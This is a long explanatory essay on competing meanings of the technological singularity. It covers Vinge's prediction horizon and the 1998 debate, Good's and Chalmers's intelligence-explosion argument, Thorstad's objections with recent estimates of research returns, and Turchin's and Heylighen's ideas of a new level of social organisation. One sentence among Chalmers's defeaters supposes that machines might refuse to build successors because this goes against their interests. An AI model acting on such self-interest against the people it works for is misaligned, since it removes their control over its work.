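Robin Hanson thought that discussions of the singularity covered too many ideas to examine any one well, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) presents comments from thirteen people and Vinge's replies. I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished contributions under the same title in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

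In his replies, Vinge said that people he had talked to before had mostly doubted whether anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind. The 1998 commentators objected most often to the claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the claim is that nobody can know what the world will be like after the singularity, which is stronger than the claim that we know little about it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell whether anything they did would help or harm. The claim could still be true, but nobody can consistently believe it and also plan, and Vinge did plan. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that humans are free to set the initial conditions, though it may be unclear what the right nudge is. In 1998 he called speculation about superhuman minds "a matter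 of life and death" if the transition is slow.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents competed, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence's creators will be able to choose its values, and that it will then have the power to arrange the world to match them. A forecaster who knew those values could therefore predict where the world would end up. To use Bostrom's own absurd example, a superintelligence that wanted as many park benches as possible would turn matter into park benches.

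This is the chess argument again, with values in place of the rules. It assumes that the creators succeed in passing on their values, and Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also accepted that even if we knew the goal, we might be unable to work out what would achieve it or imagine what life in such a world would feel like. Yudkowsky, who defended the strong view in 1998, objected that such forecasts carry over assumptions from the human world. He asked whether there would still be limited resources, conflicting goals, or even more than one agent, without which economics would have nothing to explain. His objection is much weaker against predictions based on physics, such as a limit on how fast anything can spread.

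Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy, denying that each level of intelligence is incomprehensible to the levels below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can. Our best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and narrow ones. On this view, human minds are already general, so a stronger mind would not differ from ours in that respect. Hanson added that groups of people understand things that no one member does, so humanity can understand more than a single brain can. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point at which prediction abruptly fails.

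This is a better answer to the claim that we couldn't understand superhuman minds than to the claim that we couldn't predict them. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found, and perhaps we could follow a superhuman mind's plans if it patiently explained them. But a forecaster has to work out the plans in advance and without help.

Prediction can also succeed without understanding. In an email collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney considered what insects can predict about people. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it avoids large animals, which protects it from people who want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. Finney concluded that we might predict superhuman behaviour in some simple respects without understanding the thinking behind it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an insect's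 rules fail when people do something its past has not prepared it for, such as using insecticide.

The physicist Michael Nielsen defined prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this definition, the future would be completely unpredictable if we had to treat every possibility as equally likely.

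We can avoid that by ruling out some possibilities, and Nielsen thought that physics and computer science already do so. If signals could travel faster than light, people could send messages into the past, which is one reason physicists think such signals are impossible. In 1982, researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take so long that even modest examples are impossible to solve in practice. These limits would also apply to a superhuman mind.

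Nielsen admitted that these may not be the most interesting constraints. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and noted how hard it is to forecast them even in our own society. His examples refute the claim that the future is "completely unknowable", but they do little to weaken Vinge's thesis about human affairs, the subject of Ulam's original sentence. But forecasts of institutions have always been poor, so superhuman minds would make an existing weakness worse.

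### "Qualitatively less understandable"

During the discussion, Vinge reduced his view to two statements. He said that a few more years of technical progress would make it plausible that people could create superhuman intelligence, and that this intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

By saying "less", Vinge allows that people might understand some of what happens. He also replaces the wall with a comparison to earlier inventions, which people also failed to foresee. He added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He liked the word "singularity" because in mathematics and physics it suggests a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. This explanation keeps his 1987 point about new models but leaves out the idea of a world that humans cannot understand.

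Vinge did not abandon the strong version of his claim, and he seems to have suspected it was true even while defending a weaker one. He called the weaker version a "mild form" and said that his intuition still favoured the original, although he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had also come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's but would draw on extraordinarily good unconscious intuition. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine. In his notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he kept to the mild form, describing what follows the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than previous advances. Three years later he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

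Hanson had hoped for a concept specific enough to keep a debate focused, and he complained on the email list that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because people can see some big changes coming, and Vinge was predicting changes that they would find hard to grasp. But Vinge gave no way to measure how understandable an advance is.

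Nielsen's definition suggests one way to test the claims about prediction. Every year, forecasters could assign probabilities to a range of possible events ten years ahead. Their forecasts would later be scored against a baseline of equal probability for every possibility. If the strong claim is right, forecasts that reach past the arrival of superhuman minds will score no better than the baseline. If the mild claim is right, they will beat it but score clearly worse than ten-year forecasts from earlier periods. If Hanson is right, scores will fall as forecasters look further ahead, without a special drop when superhuman minds arrive. The test requires people to notice that arrival, and Vinge allowed for a singularity that "is not recognizable".

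### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer. The horizon at sea moves with the ship, and people on different ships see different horizons, whereas the event horizon of a black hole is the same for everyone outside it. Chislenko thought that most people already found technological development unpredictable, and that the singularity had therefore arrived for them.

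Everyone has some point beyond which they cannot predict the future. Hanson observed that most people accept that the world could change beyond imagining in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this to happen within a few years.

Vinge sometimes described this limit as relative to an observer, as when he told the interviewer Blaschke that the later world is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity". When Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec objected that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible. Moravec said he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge conceded in 2008 that unintelligibility might be moot if humans became smarter along the way.

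If the horizon keeps moving, it seems that no one could reach it. Michael Lorrey, another member of the email list, concluded that the singularity will never arrive, because people will see further ahead as technology advances. den Otter (1998) replied, under the heading *Singularity: Vinge responds*, that if the word means the emergence of superintelligence, it refers to a real event at a fixed time.

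A prediction horizon can be a historical event only if people at different times find that their view stops at the same date. If people can always see fifty years ahead, their horizon is 2050 in 2000 and 2070 in 2020, and nobody ever reaches it. But if that distance shrinks by one year every year, people in 2000 can see fifty years ahead, people in 2020 can see thirty, and people in 2049 can see only one, so they all have their horizon in 2050. Vinge's theory predicts this second pattern, because no ordinary human could predict beyond the arrival of superhuman minds. The historical event would then be the arrival itself, with the horizon as one of its effects.

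The past three centuries did not follow this pattern. Someone in 1700 trying to foresee the year 2000 could have expected taxes, wars and lawsuits. Astronomers could even work out roughly where the planets would be, using the laws of motion and gravity that Newton had published thirteen years earlier. But nobody could have listed antibiotics, air travel or computers even as possibilities, because nobody yet had the idea of an antibiotic or a computer program. This is also a problem for Nielsen's account of prediction, because we can't assign any probability to a future we have never thought of.

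This person faced a singularity by the standard Vinge set in 1987, since extrapolation broke down and later generations needed new models. The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts a similar conclusion in his blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, partly because technology grew in ways that defeated long-term forecasts "even when attempted by geniuses". Yet no superhuman mind was involved, and the limit of what people could foresee was not a fixed date. Someone in 1800 knew about steam engines, and someone in 1900 knew about telephones and electric light. Each could foresee more of the year 2000 than a person in 1700 could, and the limit of what each could foresee lay at a later date.

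In an email that Finney and colleagues include, Vinge explained why he treated the coming change differently from past ones. The word "horizon", he wrote, suggests past technological changes, which the flexible human mind could absorb. He expected the next change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. But being able to learn a technology once it exists does not help people predict it. A child born in 1700 could have learned to use a computer if someone had brought her up in 2000, yet that did not help anyone in 1700 foresee computers. As far as prediction goes, Vinge's singularity could be like the industrial revolution squeezed into a few years. It would differ in kind if humans could not follow what had happened even after a patient explanation, but Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument on this point.

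## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Vinge's horizon depends on the arrival of superhuman minds. One way they could arrive is through an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machine intelligence and each improvement makes the next easier or faster. This meaning of "singularity" has the clearest causal mechanism. It gives a reason for acceleration to continue, which a curve showing past acceleration does not.

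### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. His only other premise was that designing machines is one of these activities. He concluded that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

This argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, then human designers are able to make a machine that good. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it could make one better than itself, and its successor could then do the same.

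Good compares the machine with any single person, but large organisations build computers, often over many years. A machine cleverer than any one engineer might still be a worse designer than a whole company. Defenders of the argument reply that many copies of the machine could work at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and assume that a task that would take a person a working day uses about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the company could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume systems that match expert researchers and cost no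 more to run than today's.

Chalmers sets out the full argument in three steps:

1. There will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will soon be superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

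He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, intelligent designers should be able to do the same much faster.

The second step depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the brain. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, can usually be improved once they work. Chalmers expects human-level AI either to come from an extendible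 method or to help people find one. A critic could reply that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what is possible or of what people can build, but Chalmers finds both claims implausible.

The third step needs a stronger assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to be true of one type of system, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

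Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War or another disaster could do this, and people could decide not to build such machines or to stop others from building them. The machines might also decline to create successors, perhaps because they judge it to be against their interests. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would build such machines first.

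He does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. But he admits that it is unclear whether resource shortages count. If progress stalled for lack of computer chips, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, while a critic could say that the machines had never had the ability to improve themselves. Anyone who wants to test the argument has to decide whether such a shortage counts as a defeater before a stall happens.

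### When improvements run away and when they fade

Whether repeated redesign increases ability without limit depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round adds one unit of ability. If every later round adds 1.2 times as much as the previous one, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If every later round adds only 0.8 times as much, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The gains still continue for ever, but their total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units.

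| Rounds completed | Total gain, each 1.2 times the last | Total gain, each 0.8 times the last | Years elapsed, if each round is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 26 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 187 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 45,497 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

Someone watching the fading process for five rounds would see ability rise every time, and might easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If this pattern continued for ever, intelligence would end up only about 21% above its starting level.

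The growing total becomes infinite at a finite date only if the rounds also shorten fast enough. In the last column they do, and infinitely many rounds fit into ten years.

Chalmers treats the shortening of rounds as a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. The machines could improve in either speed or design ability without improving in the other.

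### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. But he argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not shown that machine intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough. Even exponential growth can be too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He thinks unusually strong evidence is needed to claim that much faster growth would continue through several tenfold increases, and he gives four reasons to expect less growth than that.

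Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Robin Hanson likewise argues that designers trying to improve minds use up the easy improvements first. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher, so it would affect machines as well.

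Bottlenecks can also slow the process. If engineers can't shorten a tenth of a program's running time, they can make the program at most ten times faster, no matter how much they speed up the rest. Chip factories and power stations also take time to build, however clever the designer is.

His third objection concerns physical limits and shortages. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes the chips harder to cool. New factories cost billions of dollars.

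Finally, better hardware has not brought proportional gains in intelligence. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If that pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

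Thorstad also finds the positive evidence for proportionality thin. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, saying that a small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also doubts that the difference in ability was small. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability.

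He has a similar complaint about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, which he treats as the product of constant effort. But keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

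Thorstad's case is strongest against anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from Good's argument alone, because Good doesn't say how large each gain will be. Thorstad doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

### Could automated research keep accelerating?

Recent defenders of the intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether the number of researchers would grow fast enough to make up for it. If AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, whereas a better chip or drug doesn't directly create more human ones.

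In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings of chip capacity from 1971 to 2014, while research effort increased eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of effort, even though each improvement was harder than the last. This ratio overstates what researchers could have achieved alone, because the effort included spending on equipment as well as labour. But the example shows that falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration if the results of research feed back into the research.

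Economists define the returns to research, r, as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, states that rapid and sustained progress requires each doubling of inputs to at least double outputs, over many doublings. If AI does all the research, an r above 1 corresponds to a feedback exponent above 1.

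Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If these are right, Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find is true but does not lead to his conclusion. But two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

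When r is above 1, small differences in it have large effects. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. With average values from the three areas, each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI does all the research, r does not fall, and nothing else slows progress.

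Thorstad's second objection, about bottlenecks, is the reason to doubt the last assumption. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a bottleneck matters less if it keeps shrinking. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the steps stay slow, so speeding up the rest can yield at most a tenfold gain. If engineers speed up 60% of those slow steps, only 4% of the original steps stay slow and the limit rises to twenty-fivefold. Tadepalli estimates that AI removes about 60% of the remaining human-only research work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On this model, AI never automates research completely, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough.

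Tadepalli finds that an intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to learn new ones. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more work. Returns must be above 1 for both kinds of improvement. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty about both. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving.

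Tadepalli's model covers the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study how far research labour can replace computing power. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computers would not stop the process. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a bottleneck even when AI does the research. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, but nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Training runs can also be a bottleneck because they can last three months or more,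 though developers can improve a model in other ways between runs.

There is less dispute that physical limits exist. The Forethought paper accepts that any feedback loop must eventually level off, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, include a limit to software progress in their model. Defenders dispute how close the limit is. By one rough measure cited in the Forethought paper, today's language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If so, software could improve a great deal while chips stayed the same. The end of Moore's law would then not be an obstacle, because these defenders already assume a fixed stock of chips.

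They avoid Thorstad's fourth objection by measuring the total amount of research rather than the intelligence of each program. Twice as much computing power may not make a program twice as intelligent, but it can run twice as many copies, which doubles the research if the copies are good enough to do the work and don't repeat one another's work. Tadepalli thinks that numbers alone can't replace ability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

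Thorstad is still right that nobody has established the proportionality thesis. But his objections concern quantities that people can now estimate, and the central estimates of r are mostly close to or above 1. The Forethought paper gives roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would accelerate. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close to the level needed.

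### Can intelligence be multiplied?

The evidence about r can help show whether the hypothesis is false, but not whether it is coherent. To decide whether it is coherent, we have to know what it would mean for intelligence to grow by 10%. Thorstad mostly sets this question aside and grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a clear concept that applies to machines.

We only need a ranking to say that a person is more intelligent than a mouse, but we need a scale with a meaningful zero to say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. The Celsius scale doesn't have one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. IQ scores compare people with others of their age, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 70.

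Whether growth looks linear or exponential can also depend on the scale. In chess, by the usual formula, every extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Thorstad's evidence that performance has grown only linearly includes chess and Go ratings, but the same results look exponential when expressed as odds. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can't simply use odds instead, because the odds of winning at chess don't measure how well a program could design its successor.

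Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Gains of 10% per generation become equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so they are no longer proportionate. He responds by allowing only scales that agree well enough with our ordinary idea of intelligence. That idea helps us compare people with mice, but we can't use it to determine whether a mind is ten or a hundred times as intelligent as the cleverest human.

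Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that helps in creating systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible example, since a better programmer might write a program that is better still at programming. The argument also requires that other abilities people care about, such as scientific skill, grow with the first, so that an explosion in programming ability would increase them too. He treats each such link as an open question, but finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

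Replacing intelligence with performance on stated tasks makes the argument coherent but narrows its conclusion. An explosion in AI research would not automatically produce machines that are superhuman at medicine or politics. Chan and colleagues note that AI can test software changes quickly, whereas progress in fields such as biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. They think AI might become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

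Scores on a fixed set of tasks also can't explode, because they can't exceed 100%. Growth has to be measured in another way, such as by the cost of completing the tasks or the length of the tasks that AI can manage. Tadepalli uses both kinds of measure, and points out that the overall "technology level" in such models has no natural units. Only ratios between growth rates have a definite value, and even these depend on what people count as better software. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh software that does the same work more cheaply against software that can do something new.

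A direct test would keep the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, and record how long AI-driven research takes to halve the cost of a set of tasks. The process is accelerating if each halving takes less time than the one before, and fading if each takes longer. Some AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but their staff and computing power have been growing too. A few shorter halvings would not be enough to show an intelligence explosion, since r must stay above 1 until the machines are far better than people at the chosen tasks.

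### What the mechanism leaves open

An intelligence explosion can be finite. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's mechanism whether or not anything becomes infinite, and expects the laws of physics to set a limit. In his later *The Singularity: A Reply*, he defines an explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, which is a finite level. Chan and colleagues describe doublings that each take less time than the last. If these continued forever, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, which the group rejects as impossible.

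Whether the formula gives infinity also depends on what it measures. In Tadepalli's model, the technology level can go to infinity at a finite date, while the share of research tasks that AI can perform only rises towards 100%.

The mechanism doesn't make the future unpredictable either. It explains how superhuman minds might arise, but not whether people could foresee what those minds would do. Good declined to predict how later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", but he did predict that ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

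The process could also be slow. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last and took two years to design, a hundredfold increase would take 98 years. People would have decades to study the trend and correct their forecasts. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good described, but few people living through it would call it an explosion.

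## The singularity as a change in how a civilisation is organised

An intelligence explosion concerns technology, but Ulam's sentence also mentioned "changes in the mode of human life". Some writers start from that phrase and take the singularity to be a change in a civilisation's organising systems, the arrangements it uses to coordinate itself, such as markets, law, states and bureaucracies. Sandberg lists this meaning under "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation.

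If the singularity is a change in how a civilisation is organised, a civilisation passes through one when the rules that used to explain its affairs no longer do. This does not require any quantity to become infinite or any machine to be superhuman. When water freezes at zero degrees, every quantity stays finite, but the molecules lock into a lattice and the equations for a flowing liquid no longer describe them. A civilisation has no agreed equations, but people do have working rules about whom to obey, where food comes from and what decides a person's occupation. In a farming village, kinship, land and the harvest explained most of this. In an industrial city they mostly do not, because wages, firms and public offices matter more. This view also stays close to Ulam's wording, that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

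Social rules are always changing, so anyone who holds this view has to say what separates a singularity from ordinary reform, conquest and invention. The most developed answer comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves towards goals.

### New levels of control

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born cyberneticist, called the decisive kind of event a metasystem transition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, he and Cliff Joslyn define it as the creation of a larger system from copies of a smaller one. The smaller system can be of any kind, and the copies may vary. The larger system unites them and adds a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production.

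Their standard example is the multicellular body, made of cells whose ancestors lived alone. At first, the only control was whatever held the cells together. Later the cells specialised, tissues and organs formed, and hormones and nerves began to regulate them. Such transitions can build on each other. Turchin and Joslyn describe the evolution of the mind as a ladder on which each activity controls the one below. Movement is control of position, a simple reflex is control of movement, and several steps further up, culture is control of human thinking.

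The definition is clear but very broad. It also covers the formation of an army from conscripts and the arrival of Fortran, an early programming language that a translator program turns into machine instructions. Fortran did not end human affairs as we know them, so a singularity, in Turchin's terms, would have to be a metasystem transition that joins people or whole societies and includes most of humanity. It might not be the first large-scale transition, since *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (Last, 2015) counts three new levels of organisation within the human system so far.

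### Heylighen's global superorganism

Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that another such transition is approaching. He reasons that competitors who get more from the same effort tend to win, so technology wastes less and less. He calls this waste friction, and with less of it, causes have effects further away. A push may travel through a dozen hard billiard balls, but only one or two balls of soft clay. He estimates that a letter that took a month on horseback carried about 0.03 bits of information a second, while the telegraph carried 3 and the best optical cables when he wrote carried billions.

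As people affect more strangers, they get in each other's way more often. This creates pressure for institutions that reduce conflict, as priority rules do at a crossroads. Such institutions can arise without a plan through what biologists call stigmergy, in which one creature's change to the shared surroundings prompts another to act. An animal that flattens tall grass leaves a trail, which others follow and widen. Eventually the trails direct the animals more than any one animal shapes them, which Heylighen describes as a medium becoming a mediator.

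He expects the same reversal on the internet. When people link to a useful page, search engines rank it higher and send more readers there. On Wikipedia, strangers correct each other's sentences and produce an encyclopaedia that none of them planned. A better medium helps people invent further improvements to it, so he expects the change to be fast. He connects this feedback with hyperbolic growth and a date around 2040, but he thinks the change in kind matters much more than the date.

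The mediator would "eventually control" how people interact. Humanity would then form a global superorganism, a living system made up of organisms, like an ant colony. In a 2013 abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen predicts that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts, not concentrated in one AI system.

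His account of how trails and rankings come to guide people is plausible, but guidance is weaker than control. A walker can leave the trail, and a reader can ignore the top search result.

### What would count as control

*Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) discusses the control theorist William Powers's strict test for a control system. The system must have a goal, a sensor, a comparator that finds the gap between the goal and what the sensor detects, and an effector that acts to close the gap. A heating system with a thermostat has all four, but Powers held that no society does. In his view, people try to influence one another, but the highest level of control is inside each individual.

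Heylighen and Campbell prefer a looser definition of social control, which includes any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of their society than they otherwise would. Laws, conscience and watchful neighbours all fit this definition. But these are about as old as human society, so they cannot mark a new level of control.

In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen argues that markets pass even Powers's test. The goal is to satisfy demand, and the price reflects the gap between demand and supply. When the price rises, producers make more until it falls again. Nobody is in charge, because demand comes from all consumers together and supply from all producers. Powers could reply that only the consumers and producers have goals, and that the loop is a by-product of their separate efforts. Even if Heylighen is right, markets have worked this way for centuries, so they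 are not evidence of a new transition either.

A loop that covered the whole world and kept working when its parts resisted would be new. Climate policy has only some of the components of such a loop. Scientists measure the planet's temperature, and in 2015 governments agreed on a limit to its rise, so the world has a sensor, a goal and a way to compare them. It has no reliable effector, because each government decides for itself how far to cut emissions. An arrangement would be a good candidate for a new level of control if it held the temperature within the limit even when powerful states and companies pushed the other way, but not if it were a network that only gave advice.

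It would still be hard to tell when a transition had happened. Sandberg calls the metasystem model largely qualitative and says that without a detailed model of how the parts behave, the transition is "undefined". Physicists can define freezing because they know what the molecules do before and after. No comparable theory describes how closely people must depend on one another before they count as parts of one system. Sandberg also asks whether similar circumstances would produce similar forms of organisation. If they would not, someone could correctly predict a transition without knowing what it would lead to.

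Biology at least suggests some signs to look for. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) compares human societies with earlier mergers in the history of life, such as the origin of multicellular bodies, and finds that people don't appear to be merging in the same way. The parts of a merged whole interact mostly with each other, whereas a person can belong to a family, a tennis club and a profession whose members only partly overlap. Parts also become physically and permanently specialised, but people can change jobs. Parts lose complexity too. The bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, lost many of their genes, and McShea sees little evidence of similar losses in humans.

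His other reason is that natural selection builds complex wholes when the wholes reproduce at different rates, but human societies mostly persist or grow rather than reproduce. The problem is even greater for a global superorganism, which would have no rivals on Earth.

McShea doesn't rule out a transition that is incomplete or that works differently. Heylighen describes something like this when he compares society to a sponge, whose cells can also survive alone. He expects people to become freer and more varied as society becomes more integrated, so he can't use the losses seen in biology as signs of progress towards a superorganism. He also says that the important issue is how useful it is to model society as an organism, not whether it strictly is one. But a model can become more useful gradually, so its usefulness would not show whether or when a break had happened.

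### Shalizi's checklist

Cosma Shalizi avoids the problem of recognising a future transition by pointing to a past one. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, he lists six features of the singularity and finds all of them in the industrial revolution, which he says was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", and the post is partly a joke about science fiction. Each feature resembles a claim other writers make about the singularity, so each can be tested against that claim.

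Combining Kurzweil's idea with Vinge's gives a picture of technology that grows exponentially but cannot be extrapolated far ahead. The nineteenth century fits this description, though it lacked the superhuman minds Vinge described.

Shalizi's strongest item is the disorienting transformation of human life, which echoes Ulam and Kurzweil. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with him. For most of history, typical people hunted, farmed, herded, spun, dug and built, but in the richest regions only a small and shrinking share of people still do. But he describes the new world as only half made. When he wrote, one person in ten lived in a country with an average income above $20,000 a year. If most of humanity was still going through the change in 2013, it can't have been over in 1918.

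The "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time" is more a hope that often accompanies the singularity than a definition of it. By Heylighen's figures, the telegraph carried information about a hundred times faster than a letter, and optical cables were later about a billion times faster than the telegraph. Distance already mattered much less by 1918, but most of the gain in communication came afterwards.

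The fusion of humanity and machines bears only a verbal resemblance to Vinge's computer interfaces and Kurzweil's people who merge with their technology. For Vinge and Kurzweil, the merger matters because it produces superhuman intelligence, and nothing in the nineteenth century did that. Shalizi gives no example of the fusion, though factory workers had to keep pace with machines, and the Italian Futurists were celebrating the union of man and motor before 1914.

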